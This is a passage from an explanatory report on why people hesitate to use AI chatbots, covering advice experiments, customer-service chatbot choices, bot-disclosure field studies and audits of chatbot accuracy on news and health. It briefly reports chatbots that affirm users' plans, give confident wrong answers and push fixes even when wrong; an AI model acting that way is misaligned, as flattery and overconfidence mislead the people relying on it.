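The difference in trustworthiness is d = 0.92 in favour of the AI, which means that a randomly chosen person with an AI adviser would give a higher trust rating than a randomly chosen person with a human adviser about 74% of the time. This difference is more than four times as large as the average effect in Zehnle's meta-analysis, and in the opposite direction.

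Yet donations did not differ reliably between the groups. People who received no advice gave £30.40. The results are compatible with people giving anywhere from about £8 less to about £3 more after talking to an AI than after talking to a human. The amount people planned to give before the chat very strongly predicted what they gave after it.

Donations may be a poor test of whether people act on their trust. There is no correct amount to give, and most people probably had a view already. When advisers suggested an amount, the average suggestion was nearly the same, £36.70 from the AI and £35.90 from humans. Even people who trusted the AI much more had little reason to donate a different amount. A question with a right answer that people did not already know would have been a better test.

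#### Why conversations gave a different result

The clearest difference from the label experiments is that the AI and the human advisers gave different advice. The AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and was more likely to give facts about the charity and reasons for its suggestions. The label may be the most useful clue to quality when people only read a text, but in a conversation they can judge the answers for themselves, and a good answer may outweigh a label they would otherwise distrust. Reis and colleagues cite an earlier study that fits this account, in which doctors who did not know the source rated AI answers to medical questions as better and more empathetic than other doctors' answers.

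People's beliefs about the source seem to explain little of the gap. Only 64% of those who chatted with a human believed they had. Maier and colleagues repeated the analysis with just these people, and the AI still scored much higher on trust, rationality and quality of advice.

Maier's experiment also used a much weaker human alternative. Reis's participants compared AI with a doctor, whereas Maier's human advisers were other participants who had no special knowledge of charities and wrote 65 words on average. Zehnle's results suggest that people have little or no preference for a non-expert human over AI. Maier's experiment shows that people trusted an AI that wrote a lot more than a stranger who wrote little, but it didn't test whether they would trust the AI more than a doctor or a charity's staff.

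In conversation, the AI affirmed people's plans far more often than humans did, and people who felt that their adviser agreed with them were less likely to call the adviser manipulative. Among those with an AI adviser, however, the correlation between perceived agreement and trust was only 0.22, which would account for about 5% of the variation in trust. The facts and reasons probably mattered more than flattery, though the experiment did not vary them separately.

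Participants in Maier's experiment never found out whether the AI had made a mistake. Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in the model because they saw the correct answer after each forecast. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback, so their trust can stay high whether or not it is justified. Researchers need to measure separately how often chatbots are wrong. The high ratings in Maier's experiment are also weak evidence about security concerns, because people discussing an anonymous donation have little to lose from a leak, unlike someone describing symptoms.

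An experiment that combined the two designs would help separate these explanations. Researchers could let people have real conversations about their own health with either an AI or a doctor, and randomly vary what they were told about the source. If the AI label still lowered trust after several good answers, the reluctance would have little to do with the quality of the advice. If the effect disappeared, experience could plausibly reduce some of the hesitancy.

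Talking to the AI might change people's minds, but only if they are willing to start. Maier and colleagues assigned participants to talk to the AI, and those participants had already signed up for online research. A patient who sees the word "chatbot" on a clinic's website and phones instead never has that conversation.

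## Customer service: choosing between a chatbot and a person

Researchers can directly study how people choose between a chatbot and a person in customer service, where someone with a wrong bill often has to decide whether to try the company's chatbot or wait for a person. These two options usually work differently, whereas the advice in the label experiments was identical.

In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) first surveyed 400 Americans about a recent contact with customer service. They ran the survey in two waves, in June 2022 and July 2023, and randomly assigned people to recall either a chatbot or a human agent.

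| | Chatbot | Human agent |
|---|---|---|
| Waited less than a minute | over 75% | 24% to 33% |
| Got the request resolved | 34% to 42% | 79% to 87% |
| Average satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Chatbots were quicker to reach but failed more often than they succeeded. The comparison with human staff is rough, because people may take different kinds of problems to each. Many chatbot users also had no choice, since only 27% in the first wave and 39% in the second said the company had offered them different kinds of support.

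### When starting with the chatbot saves time

Suppose a chatbot takes 2 minutes and resolves 60% of requests, while a person takes 8 minutes, including the wait, and resolves all of them. A customer who starts with the chatbot always spends 2 minutes on it and has a 40% chance of needing the person as well:

2 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.2 minutes on average

Starting with the chatbot saves 2.8 minutes on average. It would save time as long as the chatbot resolved more than a quarter of requests. At exactly a quarter, the customer would spend an average of 2 + 0.75 × 8 = 8 minutes, the same as going straight to a person.

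Real chatbots can be a worse choice than this calculation implies, because it assumes that a failed chat leads straight into the normal queue. In the first wave of the survey, 30% of chatbot users had to call a different number to resolve the issue. If the chatbot resolves only 34% of requests, and each failure adds just over a minute to find the number and explain the problem again, going straight to a person is quicker on average. If it resolves 60%, each failure would have to add 7 minutes for the person to be quicker. Some customers who skip the chatbot may therefore have judged its performance correctly.

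### Gatekeeper aversion

Kagan and colleagues then tested whether people would choose a chatbot when they knew exactly how well it worked. In the main experiment, 597 people each made 33 choices between an option representing a human agent and one representing a chatbot. The agent option had 20 seconds in line and 20 seconds of service that always succeeded. The chatbot option had no line but a stated chance of failure, and if it failed, the customer had to queue for the agent. The researchers varied the chatbot's success rate, its speed and the wait after a failure. Participants received a fixed payment but first had to sit through three of their choices, picked at random, so choosing a slower option could make them wait longer.

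People chose the chatbot more often when it was faster or more reliable, but less often than they would have if they had been minimising their average time. In the choices where the chatbot was quicker on average, the share who picked it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than this would predict.

Most of the shortfall came from the two-stage process rather than the chatbot. Participants who saw the same two options without any mention of a chatbot or an agent also avoided the two-stage option, and adding the labels lowered its share by no more than about 10 percentage points. Kagan and colleagues use the term gatekeeper aversion for this reluctance to start with a stage that may fail and pass you on to someone else. It would apply just as much to a human receptionist who could deal with only half of all requests. Algorithm aversion is different because it would put people off even a chatbot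 that resolved every request.

Gatekeeper aversion has two parts:

- Transfer aversion is a dislike of going through more than one stage. To isolate it, the researchers made the second option always take two stages, with no uncertainty about its length. Someone minimising time would have chosen it in about 5.5 of every 11 choices, but participants chose it in only about 4.4.
- Risk aversion is a dislike of not knowing how long something will take. When the second stage became uncertain again, with the same average times, people chose the option even less.

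(The paper's text assigns the figures behind that 4.4 to the other option, apparently by mistake, since they would then contradict its conclusion.)

Neither part is obviously irrational. In the 2-minute and 8-minute example, starting with the chatbot takes 2 minutes if it works and 10 if the customer then needs a person. A customer who has to leave in nine minutes should choose the person, because that will certainly take 8 minutes.

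The chatbots in the experiment also saved very little time, an average of only 10 seconds for the best one, or 20 in a version with longer waits. A participant who disliked being passed on could avoid it by giving up those few seconds, so the results do not show how many people would give up 2.8 minutes for the same reason.

### Whether the word "chatbot" matters

Before the main experiment, the researchers tested whether people preferred a human when the two services were otherwise the same. In one test, 113 people spent 20 seconds with a simulated chatbot and 20 seconds with a simulated human agent, then chose one for another 40 seconds. Almost exactly half, 56 people, chose the agent. In another test, 100 people chose whether a human or a chatbot would handle the first stage, with a 50% chance of failure either way, and 49 chose the human. Tests of this size could miss a preference of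 almost 10 percentage points, but they rule out a strong one.

Algorithm aversion did appear when the stakes were higher. Doubling all the waiting times reduced the chatbot's share by 4.4 points on average. With the longer times, people were also less likely to choose the two-stage option if they knew it was a chatbot, whereas the label made no detectable difference with the shorter times. Kagan and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion amplifies gatekeeper aversion, but the evidence is thin because the label's effect with the longer times was only just significant (p = .046).

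A later experiment supports it better. When research assistants played the agent in a real text chat, the chatbot's share fell by 7 points compared with the version in which both were simulated. In another version, participants held down a button while dealing with the agent but pressed a series of keys for the chatbot, and the chatbot's share fell by 10 points. The researchers meant the button to make the agent feel more human, but holding one button may also be easier than pressing several keys, so the 7-point result is more convincing.

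### What made people more willing

Kagan and colleagues also tested the effect of showing people the average total time for each option. This raised the chatbot's share by up to 20 points when waits were long, but had no detectable effect when they were short. The information didn't make the chatbot any more certain or remove the second stage. A plausible explanation is that some people had not worked out which option was quicker, which is hard to do in your head. If so, part of what looks like aversion to chatbots comes from the difficulty of that calculation.

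Being open about the chatbot's limits showed the opposite pattern. One chatbot said when it could not help, while another always suggested a solution, even a wrong one. When waits were short, people chose the open chatbot more often, by 5 to 10 percentage points in the choices where it was the quicker option. When waits were long, openness made no detectable difference.

People also chose the chatbot more often when they would have a shorter wait for an agent if it failed. In a simulation based on these choices, giving customers whom the chatbot had failed a 10% shorter wait than those who went straight to an agent cut staffing costs by 11.5% to 14.7%, more than either kind of information did. Combining all three measures saved up to 19.7%. The study did not test these savings at a company, and they depend on customers responding to minutes of waiting as participants did to seconds.

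The researchers have since published the work as *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, with more emphasis on planning. They argue that a firm adding a chatbot also needs to rethink its staffing and queues, and that failing to anticipate customers' aversion can raise its costs.

### Telling people that a bot is calling

Field experiments, which observe real customers, have mostly studied calls that companies make. In the best known, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either a voice chatbot or a human worker. When customers did not know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing this at the start of the call cut purchases by 79.7%.

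Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was weaker among people who had used AI before and when the disclosure came later. According to RTInsights' *Credible Chatbots Outperform Humans*, some customers were told only after the conversation and others only after they had bought something. Late disclosure protects sales because it withholds information that many customers would have acted on, so those sales are not evidence that people had stopped minding chatbots.

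The 79.7% figure is a poor guide to customer service today. These customers had not asked for the call and had no problem they needed solved, so they lost little by hanging up, whereas someone who contacts a company about a missing refund has a reason to persevere. The calls also followed a tight script, and before 2020 most people had dealt only with talking machines that could do little more than follow one. People who heard that a chatbot was calling therefore had reason to expect a poor conversation.

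A later experiment found a much smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. Its voice chatbot called 11,000 drivers to offer them work. Disclosing at the start that the caller was an AI lowered the chance of a response by about 11 percentage points, from roughly 85% to 74% for a baseline driver in their statistical model.

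Disclosure had no detectable effect on whether drivers showed an intention to accept the order. Xu and colleagues' estimates make a drop of more than about 2.5 points unlikely. A driver who hangs up may lose a job, so he has a reason to keep talking that Luo's customers did not have. The disclosure was also brief and somewhat confusing. In the sample script, the chatbot introduces itself as the company's AI customer service and then, in its next turn, as "the dispatcher".

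When the chatbot spoke with hesitations such as "um" and "uh", the share of drivers who showed an intention to accept rose by about 20 percentage points. When it hesitated and also disclosed that it was a machine, the share was still 15 points higher than for a chatbot that did neither. Drivers could therefore respond better to a chatbot that sounded human even when they knew it was a machine. The paper appeared in January 2026, but the experiment took place before mid-December 2022, so it provides little evidence about how people respond to voice systems built on current AI.

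People may respond less to an AI caller than to a human one, even when the AI is competent. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied calls urging borrowers to make overdue repayments and found AI callers substantially less effective than human ones. Switching to human callers after six days closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later ones. One possible reason is that a promise to a machine feels less binding, even to a borrower who believes what the AI says.

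The law sometimes requires companies to tell customers that they are dealing with a bot. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* cites a 2018 California disclosure law, and its findings are meant to help businesses that face such rules. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Australians shun AI customer service for human help* that 89% of Australians surveyed by Twilio, which sells customer communication software, wanted companies to tell them explicitly when they were dealing with AI. A company that discloses may lose some responses, but the law is there to protect a customer's choice to hang up on a sales bot.

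### Lower ratings for the same service

In *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots*, Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues (2023) measured how customers felt about the service afterwards, whereas the studies of sales and freight calls measured whether people cooperated. They ran six experiments in which people dealt with a bot or a human. The University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* describes transactions in coffee shops and with online hotel booking agents and phone companies. The researchers sometimes told participants that their chatbot was a human.

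Customers rated the service lower when they thought a bot had provided it, even if the service was identical. They were also less willing to use the company again or recommend it. The main reason was a belief that the company had automated to cut its own costs at the customer's expense. Two changes overcame the effect:

- When the company shared its savings through lower prices, customers rated the bot and the human equally.
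- When the bot was far faster than the human and answered every question, customers rated the bot higher.

Kagan's preliminary tests found no preference between a human agent and a chatbot that performed equally well, which seems to conflict with this result. But those participants were choosing between two simulated services, with no company to suspect of saving money. If customers mainly resent the company's motive, the resentment should disappear when there is no company. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a person can be content to use a chatbot but still rate the company lower for using one.

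Customers' suspicion about companies' motives is at least partly right. Saving on staff is a major reason companies introduce chatbots, and the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) reports that 31% of customer service leaders have made AI-driven layoffs or plan to by early 2027. However, 85% of leaders are also giving human agents new tasks. Customers who expect chatbots to make people harder to reach have grounds for concern similar to those of the patients who feared that health chatbots would limit their access to doctors.

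### Company chatbots in 2026

Customers still rarely use company chatbots. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 business and private customers in February and March 2026 and found that only 7% had used a company's chatbot or digital assistant in their latest contact with customer service. Gartner (2023) had found 8% in the winter of 2022 to 2023. General-purpose chatbots improved greatly between the two surveys, but use of company chatbots did not rise.

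In the 2026 survey, 49% said they would willingly have used a chatbot if one had been available. Gartner attributes the gap between 49% and 7% to bad experiences, but some of those customers presumably had no chatbot to use, so the gap overstates reluctance.

Roughly a fifth of the same customers had used an outside AI tool, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, about three times the share who had used the company's own chatbot. Gartner reports that the use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year. A general dislike of machines cannot explain why people with a service problem use these tools but avoid the company's chatbot.

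Outside tools such as ChatGPT may be better at understanding questions than the company's chatbot. They also do not control access to the company's staff, so gatekeeper aversion would apply to the company's chatbot but not to them. A customer can ask ChatGPT how to word a complaint while waiting on hold, and keeps their place in the queue even if the answer is useless. However, an outside tool cannot look up an order or issue a refund, so customers still have to contact the company for those.

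Vendors' surveys suggest that company chatbots often fail. In Twilio's survey, 83% of Australians said they try to avoid AI agents and speak to a person. They spend an average of 101 seconds trying to reach one, while using the AI saves 63 seconds. That saving doesn't help someone whose problem remains. Only 25% said that AI agents fully resolve their query most or all of the time, and about half said they rarely or never do. Australia did worst on this measure of any market surveyed, and 57% of Australians felt frustrated or undervalued when a company directed them to a bot, compared with 37% worldwide. The Australian figures therefore probably overstate the problem elsewhere.

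Companies have had trouble with AI customer service too. Stacker's *Why 74% of AI customer service chatbots are pulled offline after launch* (2026) reports a survey of 2,527 business decision-makers. It describes chatbots that companies took offline and then restarted, so the 74% is better evidence of faulty launches than of a return to human staff. In a Gartner survey, only 24% of customer service leaders could show positive financial returns across their uses of AI.

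### Past failures or dislike of machines

Kagan and colleagues asked 202 people in 2023 which of four statements described them best. Their answers, which appear in Kagan and colleagues' appendix, help separate doubts about chatbots' ability from a preference for human company:

| Preference and reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Human agents, because they can handle more complicated requests | 54% |
| Human agents, because I like interacting with a human | 16% |
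| Chatbots, because they are faster to access | 17% |
| Chatbots, because I do not like interacting with a human | 12% |

About three-quarters of those who preferred human agents gave ability as the reason. People who like human contact for its own sake only slightly outnumbered those who would rather avoid it. The list of reasons left out some, such as worry about personal data or resentment of cost-cutting, so people with those reasons had to choose another.

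Other surveys also suggest that performance matters to customers. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on a US poll of 1,001 adults for Parloa, which sells AI service agents. The most common top complaint about customer service was a bot that doesn't understand the customer, chosen by 26%, ahead of long hold times at 23%. Only 14% trusted AI with complex requests, but 85% said they were at least somewhat likely to embrace an automated system that resolved their issue nine times out of ten. Parloa has an interest in that result, and agreeing to use a hypothetical system that nearly always works is not much of a commitment.

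Access to a person matters even to customers who like AI. Gartner found that 50% of customers find service easier when companies use generative AI, yet 87% call it essential to be able to reach a human agent. Among customers unwilling to use AI, the most common answer about what might change their minds was being able to switch to a person. Some of them may intend to switch immediately, but the others seem to worry about getting stuck, a risk a company could remove without improving the chatbot.

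Past failures can keep people away long after a chatbot improves. Only 27% of customers in Gartner's survey would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. In the 2023 survey, 25% of chatbot users were willing to use the same one again, but that figure comes from only about 40 people. Someone who gave up on a bank's chatbot in 2023 may now be avoiding a much better one, and can find out only by risking another wasted conversation. In Kagan's experiment, people who had used chatbots in everyday life chose the chatbot 13% to 26% more often than people who had not. Experience may have reassured them, or they may have used chatbots because they already liked them.

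Some of the reluctance seems to be about machines themselves. The clearest sign in Kagan's experiments is the 7-point drop when real people played the agent, though this is much smaller than the effect of the two-stage process. Castelo's customers also rated identical service lower when it came from a chatbot, but mostly because of what they believed about the company.

None of these experiments tested fear of a data leak, and Kagan and colleagues leave privacy to future research. Twilio's survey suggests that privacy could matter. In it, 71% of Australians trusted AI to process a return, but only 42% trusted it to make a purchase or payment, where a mistake or a theft would cost them money. Customers often have to share information with human agents too. In the first wave of Kagan's survey, 71% of people who spoke to a human agent had to give details such as their name, address or order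 number, compared with 42% of those who used a chatbot.

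## Accuracy: how often chatbots are wrong and whether users notice

Customers often avoid a company's chatbot because they expect it to fail, and they can usually tell when it has, for example when a refund doesn't arrive. Mistakes are harder to notice with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which nearly always produce an answer. Whether people are right to doubt the accuracy of these chatbots depends on how often the answers are wrong and whether users can tell which ones are.

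### Why chatbots make confident mistakes

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text which words are likely to come next. A false sentence can fit those patterns as well as a true one, so a chatbot can give a fluent answer that is wrong.

Training also rewards guessing. Suppose a test gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so the model scores best if it always guesses. If each wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would earn 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, and saying "I don't know" would score higher. In 2025, OpenAI researchers suggested changing tests in this direction, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC.

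Searching the web gives a chatbot newer information, but the sources may be out of date or the model may misread them. When journalists asked "Who is the Pope?" in late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini answered "Francis", who had died in April. Copilot's answer even included the date of his death. Chatbots that can search also decline fewer questions, so they answer some that they should have declined. The EBU report cites an audit by NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, in which refusals fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later.

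Error rates also vary with the question. Excluding sourcing problems, the EBU's reviewers found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, but in 47% of answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake. The number of hosts was settled, while the reported death toll kept changing.

A chatbot's answer can also depend on the wording or language of the prompt. In an example from Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, ChatGPT agreed both that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in which models answered questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

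### Questions about the news

A widely cited figure is that 45% of AI answers about the news have a significant problem. It comes from the EBU test, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers from May and June 2025. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Copilot and Perplexity. The figure was still being cited in July 2026, when the answers were more than a year old, for example in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

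The 45% covers much more than false statements. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, with rates between 18% and 22% for each of the four chatbots. Significant sourcing problems were more common, at 31%, because many answers had links that didn't support the claim or no links at all. The journalists had told the chatbots to use material from the journalists' own organisations where possible. Few ordinary users would do that, so the sourcing result may not apply to them.

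The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Among its own answers, the share with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in six months, a drop too large to plausibly be chance. The share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance given the sample sizes of 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The comparison may understate the improvement because the BBC used paid versions of some chatbots in the first round and free versions in the second.

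Three later tests measured different kinds of error. NewsGuard's August 2025 audit counted answers containing a falsehood (Euronews, 2025). Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, scored 12,542 answers to questions about news and public affairs for a report it released in May 2026. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread.

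| Test | Date | What counted as a failure | Share of answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | May to June 2025 | A significant problem with accuracy | 20% overall |
| NewsGuard, in Euronews | August 2025 | Containing a falsehood | Claude 10%, Gemini 17%, ChatGPT 40% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | At least one factual error | ChatGPT 9%, Gemini 25%, Claude 41%, Grok 43% |
| NPR | July 2026 | Not clearly debunking a false story | About 25% overall |

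Claude did best in NewsGuard's audit and ChatGPT was among the worst, but in Forum AI's test ChatGPT did far better than Claude. The companies had probably updated their models between the two tests, which also measured different strengths. A chatbot can be good at rejecting propaganda and still get dates and prices wrong. These tests therefore don't give a stable ranking of which chatbots make the fewest mistakes.

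Forum AI found an error in about 30% of all answers, but the share of individual statements that are false can be much lower. If an answer contains 18 separate facts, each with a 98% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is about 30% (1 − 0.98¹⁸). Many of the errors were small, such as a share price that was off by a few dollars. Others were serious. Gemini put the rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%.

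The company used AI judges, which agreed with its human experts 86% of the time, so some of the reported errors may be the judges' mistakes. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a higher error rate, nearly 36%, for answers about elections. It also reports that 90% of election answers failed the test, but that figure counts political bias and poor choice of sources as well as errors.

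A chatbot's error rate matters less to a hesitant person than how the chatbot compares with what they would use instead. NPR, unusually, tested this and found that chatbots left a false story completely unchallenged less often than search engines did, even though NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have made search look worse on questions about Russian propaganda. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both chatbots and ordinary search.

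Google objected, fairly, that such questions are rare in normal use. The test measures how well chatbots resist deliberate falsehoods.

### Questions about health

Even a chatbot that can produce the right answer to a health question may not help the person asking. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine falling ill at home. Each person was given up to two of ten scenarios. For each one, they listed the conditions that might explain the illness and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had set the correct answers. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any other resource, such as a search engine.

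People using a chatbot identified relevant medical conditions in about a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. They did no better than the control group.

The same models were highly accurate when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports that the models' performance at identifying conditions fell by more than half when lay people asked, mainly because people struggled to provide the necessary context. In 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, people often gave incomplete or incorrect information, but the models also sometimes misled them, according to Nature Asia (2026).

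All three models date from 2024, so these results don't show how often current chatbots are wrong. Better models could fix part of the problem by asking better questions. Someone with a bad headache may not know that a stiff neck matters, and will mention it only if the chatbot asks. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tests how chatbots respond to vague descriptions of symptoms. It describes a reply that puts the most important question for the user at the end, where a dizzy person could easily miss it.

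A 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, cited in *CARE-Bench*, also found serious errors in ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's newer service for health questions. In written test cases, the service recommended too little urgency for 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much for 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. Patients therefore have good reason to doubt this kind of advice, whether it tells them to see a doctor or stay home.

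People with medical training can get much more from the same technology. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Those with a model got 77.5% of the diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for the others. For one rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with a model made the correct diagnosis and none of the others did. The students could tell which findings mattered and recognise a plausible diagnosis, which Bean's participants often could not do.

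### Government and consumer information

Questions about public services have official answers, so errors are easier to establish. In 2026 the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But some presented old rules or figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A tenant in Glasgow, for example, might be given English tenancy rules, which don't apply in Scotland.

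Asking every day also exposed a few inconsistent answers. One good answer is limited evidence that a chatbot is reliable, because it may answer the same question differently the next day.

The Open Data Institute, a research organisation, found a similar problem when it tested 11 models on questions about UK government services, using more than 22,000 pairs of questions and answers it built from the government's website. The models could answer the questions, but their performance varied widely, and a small share of answers were far worse than the rest. Smaller models often performed about as well as large ones such as ChatGPT 4.1, released in 2025, so paying for a bigger model did not necessarily help.

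For *Can you trust AI?*, the consumer group Which? tested six AI tools on subjects including health, money and the law. One problem was that some tools recommended dubious paid services when free ones were available. A user who checked every fact in such an answer and found them all correct could still lose money by following it.

### What users notice

Most regular users say they have seen chatbots make mistakes. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. In May 2025, 81% said they had received false or inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days, including 27% who said this happened "rarely". Just over half therefore reported errors at least sometimes.

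The 81% reflects only the errors people noticed, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots are wrong. The survey also excluded people who used AI less than once a month, so it left out anyone who had stopped using chatbots because of errors.

An experiment the following month suggests that people miss most errors if they don't check. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US users a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol. Each person saw either a correct version or one with serious mistakes, such as advice to water the plant every day or to start on five times the usual dose of labetalol.

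On average, people rated the right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63. With a difference this small (d = 0.16), a randomly chosen rating of a right answer would be higher than one of a wrong answer about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Participants saw one screenshot and answered within minutes. People would probably check an answer more closely before acting on it, at least if it gave a drug dose.

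#### Confidence labels and sources

The experiment mainly tested factuality indicators, features meant to help people judge whether an answer is true. Some participants saw a label, speech bubble or percentage showing high or low confidence. Others saw icons for the answer's sources, with or without a sentence about how much the sources agreed. A control group saw only the answer.

The type of indicator made little difference, though people initially trusted answers with a simple confidence label or source icons slightly more than answers with a percentage. The level of confidence mattered more. People rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 for accuracy and those marked as low confidence 3.62, a gap about as large as the one between right and wrong answers. The researchers had put high and low markings on both right and wrong answers, so people rated wrong answers marked as high confidence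 about as accurate as right answers marked as low confidence.

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the indicators no longer affected their trust. Those who had seen a right answer now trusted the chatbot more than those who had seen a wrong one (d = 1.94), so a random person from the first group would trust it more than a random person from the second about 91% of the time. Like the people who watched a statistical model make forecasts, participants reacted strongly to a visible error. Among those who had seen a confidence marking, trust fell by 1.42 points after a wrong answer but rose by only 0.45 after a right one.

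In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that people disagreed about what a confidence score means. Some took a score of 85% as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so she would see no need to check it herself.

#### Tone and warnings

Most chatbots don't show a confidence score, so people have to judge an answer by its tone. Several broadcasters in the EBU test complained that answers sounded as authoritative as a news article whether or not they were right. Gemini replied that no NASA astronauts had been stuck on the International Space Station and suggested the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film, although astronauts had spent nine months there instead of eight days.

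A chatbot's warning may come too late to correct a false impression. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI presented the false story as a report by a French magazine and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

General warnings such as "AI can make mistakes" are unpopular. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 and had them highlight the phrases they found helpful or unhelpful in sample notices. People preferred notices that advised them to check the answer, and they wanted to know how. The study recommends that companies avoid repeating vague warnings. Three of the five researchers work at Google, which has a commercial interest in fewer warnings. The survey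 also tested only whether people liked the notices, not whether the notices made them more careful.

### How people check

Kelley and colleagues found that 70% of adults thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does. Users and non-users were about equally likely to say that it often makes mistakes, after adjusting for other attitudes, but non-users trusted its results least. Distrust of chatbots' accuracy is one of the most common reasons people give for avoiding them, but knowing that chatbots make mistakes doesn't seem to distinguish non-users from users. Users may expect to catch the mistakes, or may ask about things where a mistake does little harm.

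Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking AI answers, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. About a quarter of the 890 mentioned comparing answers with other sources, often through a search engine. Reasons for checking included past errors, important subjects and fear of embarrassment at work. Those who didn't check said that the task was unimportant, that they trusted AI or that checking would defeat the purpose of using it. One respondent, who used AI to be quick, called checking "an extra step".

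In Warren's survey, about 95% said they verified answers some of the time. That figure is higher partly because all the respondents used AI regularly and could pick verification methods from a list instead of describing their own. But *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links.

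Some people check only when something looks wrong, including 11% of Kelley's respondents. This works for absurd answers, but Warren's participants could barely tell wrong answers from right ones by looking at them. A false dose of labetalol looks as plausible as the correct one to anyone who doesn't know the drug.

### Calibrated trust

To judge whether trust is calibrated, or matched to real performance, it helps to separate four possibilities for a single answer:

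| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person relies on it | The person benefits | Over-trust |
| The person does not rely on it | Undue distrust | The person avoids a mistake |

Hesitancy makes people less likely to rely on a chatbot's answers. This protects them from wrong answers, but they also lose the benefit of right ones. A fall in hesitancy therefore helps only if the benefit of relying more on right answers outweighs the harm from any extra reliance on wrong ones.

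Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. She can't tell which are right, and at first she relies on half of them. An advertising campaign could persuade her to rely on 90% of them. Or she could learn to check the answers and avoid most of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers she relies on | Wrong answers she relies on | Net time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 | 10 | −200 minutes |
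| After the campaign | 72 | 18 | −360 minutes |
| After learning to check | 72 | 4 | 480 minutes |

The last column is based on an assumed saving of 10 minutes for each right answer and an assumed loss of an hour for each wrong one. On those figures, the campaign makes her less hesitant but leaves her worse off. If a wrong answer lost her only 20 minutes, the campaign would help, raising her net saving from 200 minutes to 360. The break-even point is a loss of 40 minutes per wrong answer, because she gets four right answers for every wrong one. Time spent checking would reduce the gain in the last row, but would cancel it only if it averaged almost five minutes per answer.

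Like the campaign, a high-confidence label makes both right and wrong answers more believable. Warren and colleagues cite research in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-trust but also led people to reject more correct answers. Checking sources comes closest to the third row. In another study they cite, people who checked sources were better at judging when to rely on an answer, though they still trusted some wrong ones.

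#### Evidence of over-trust and undue distrust

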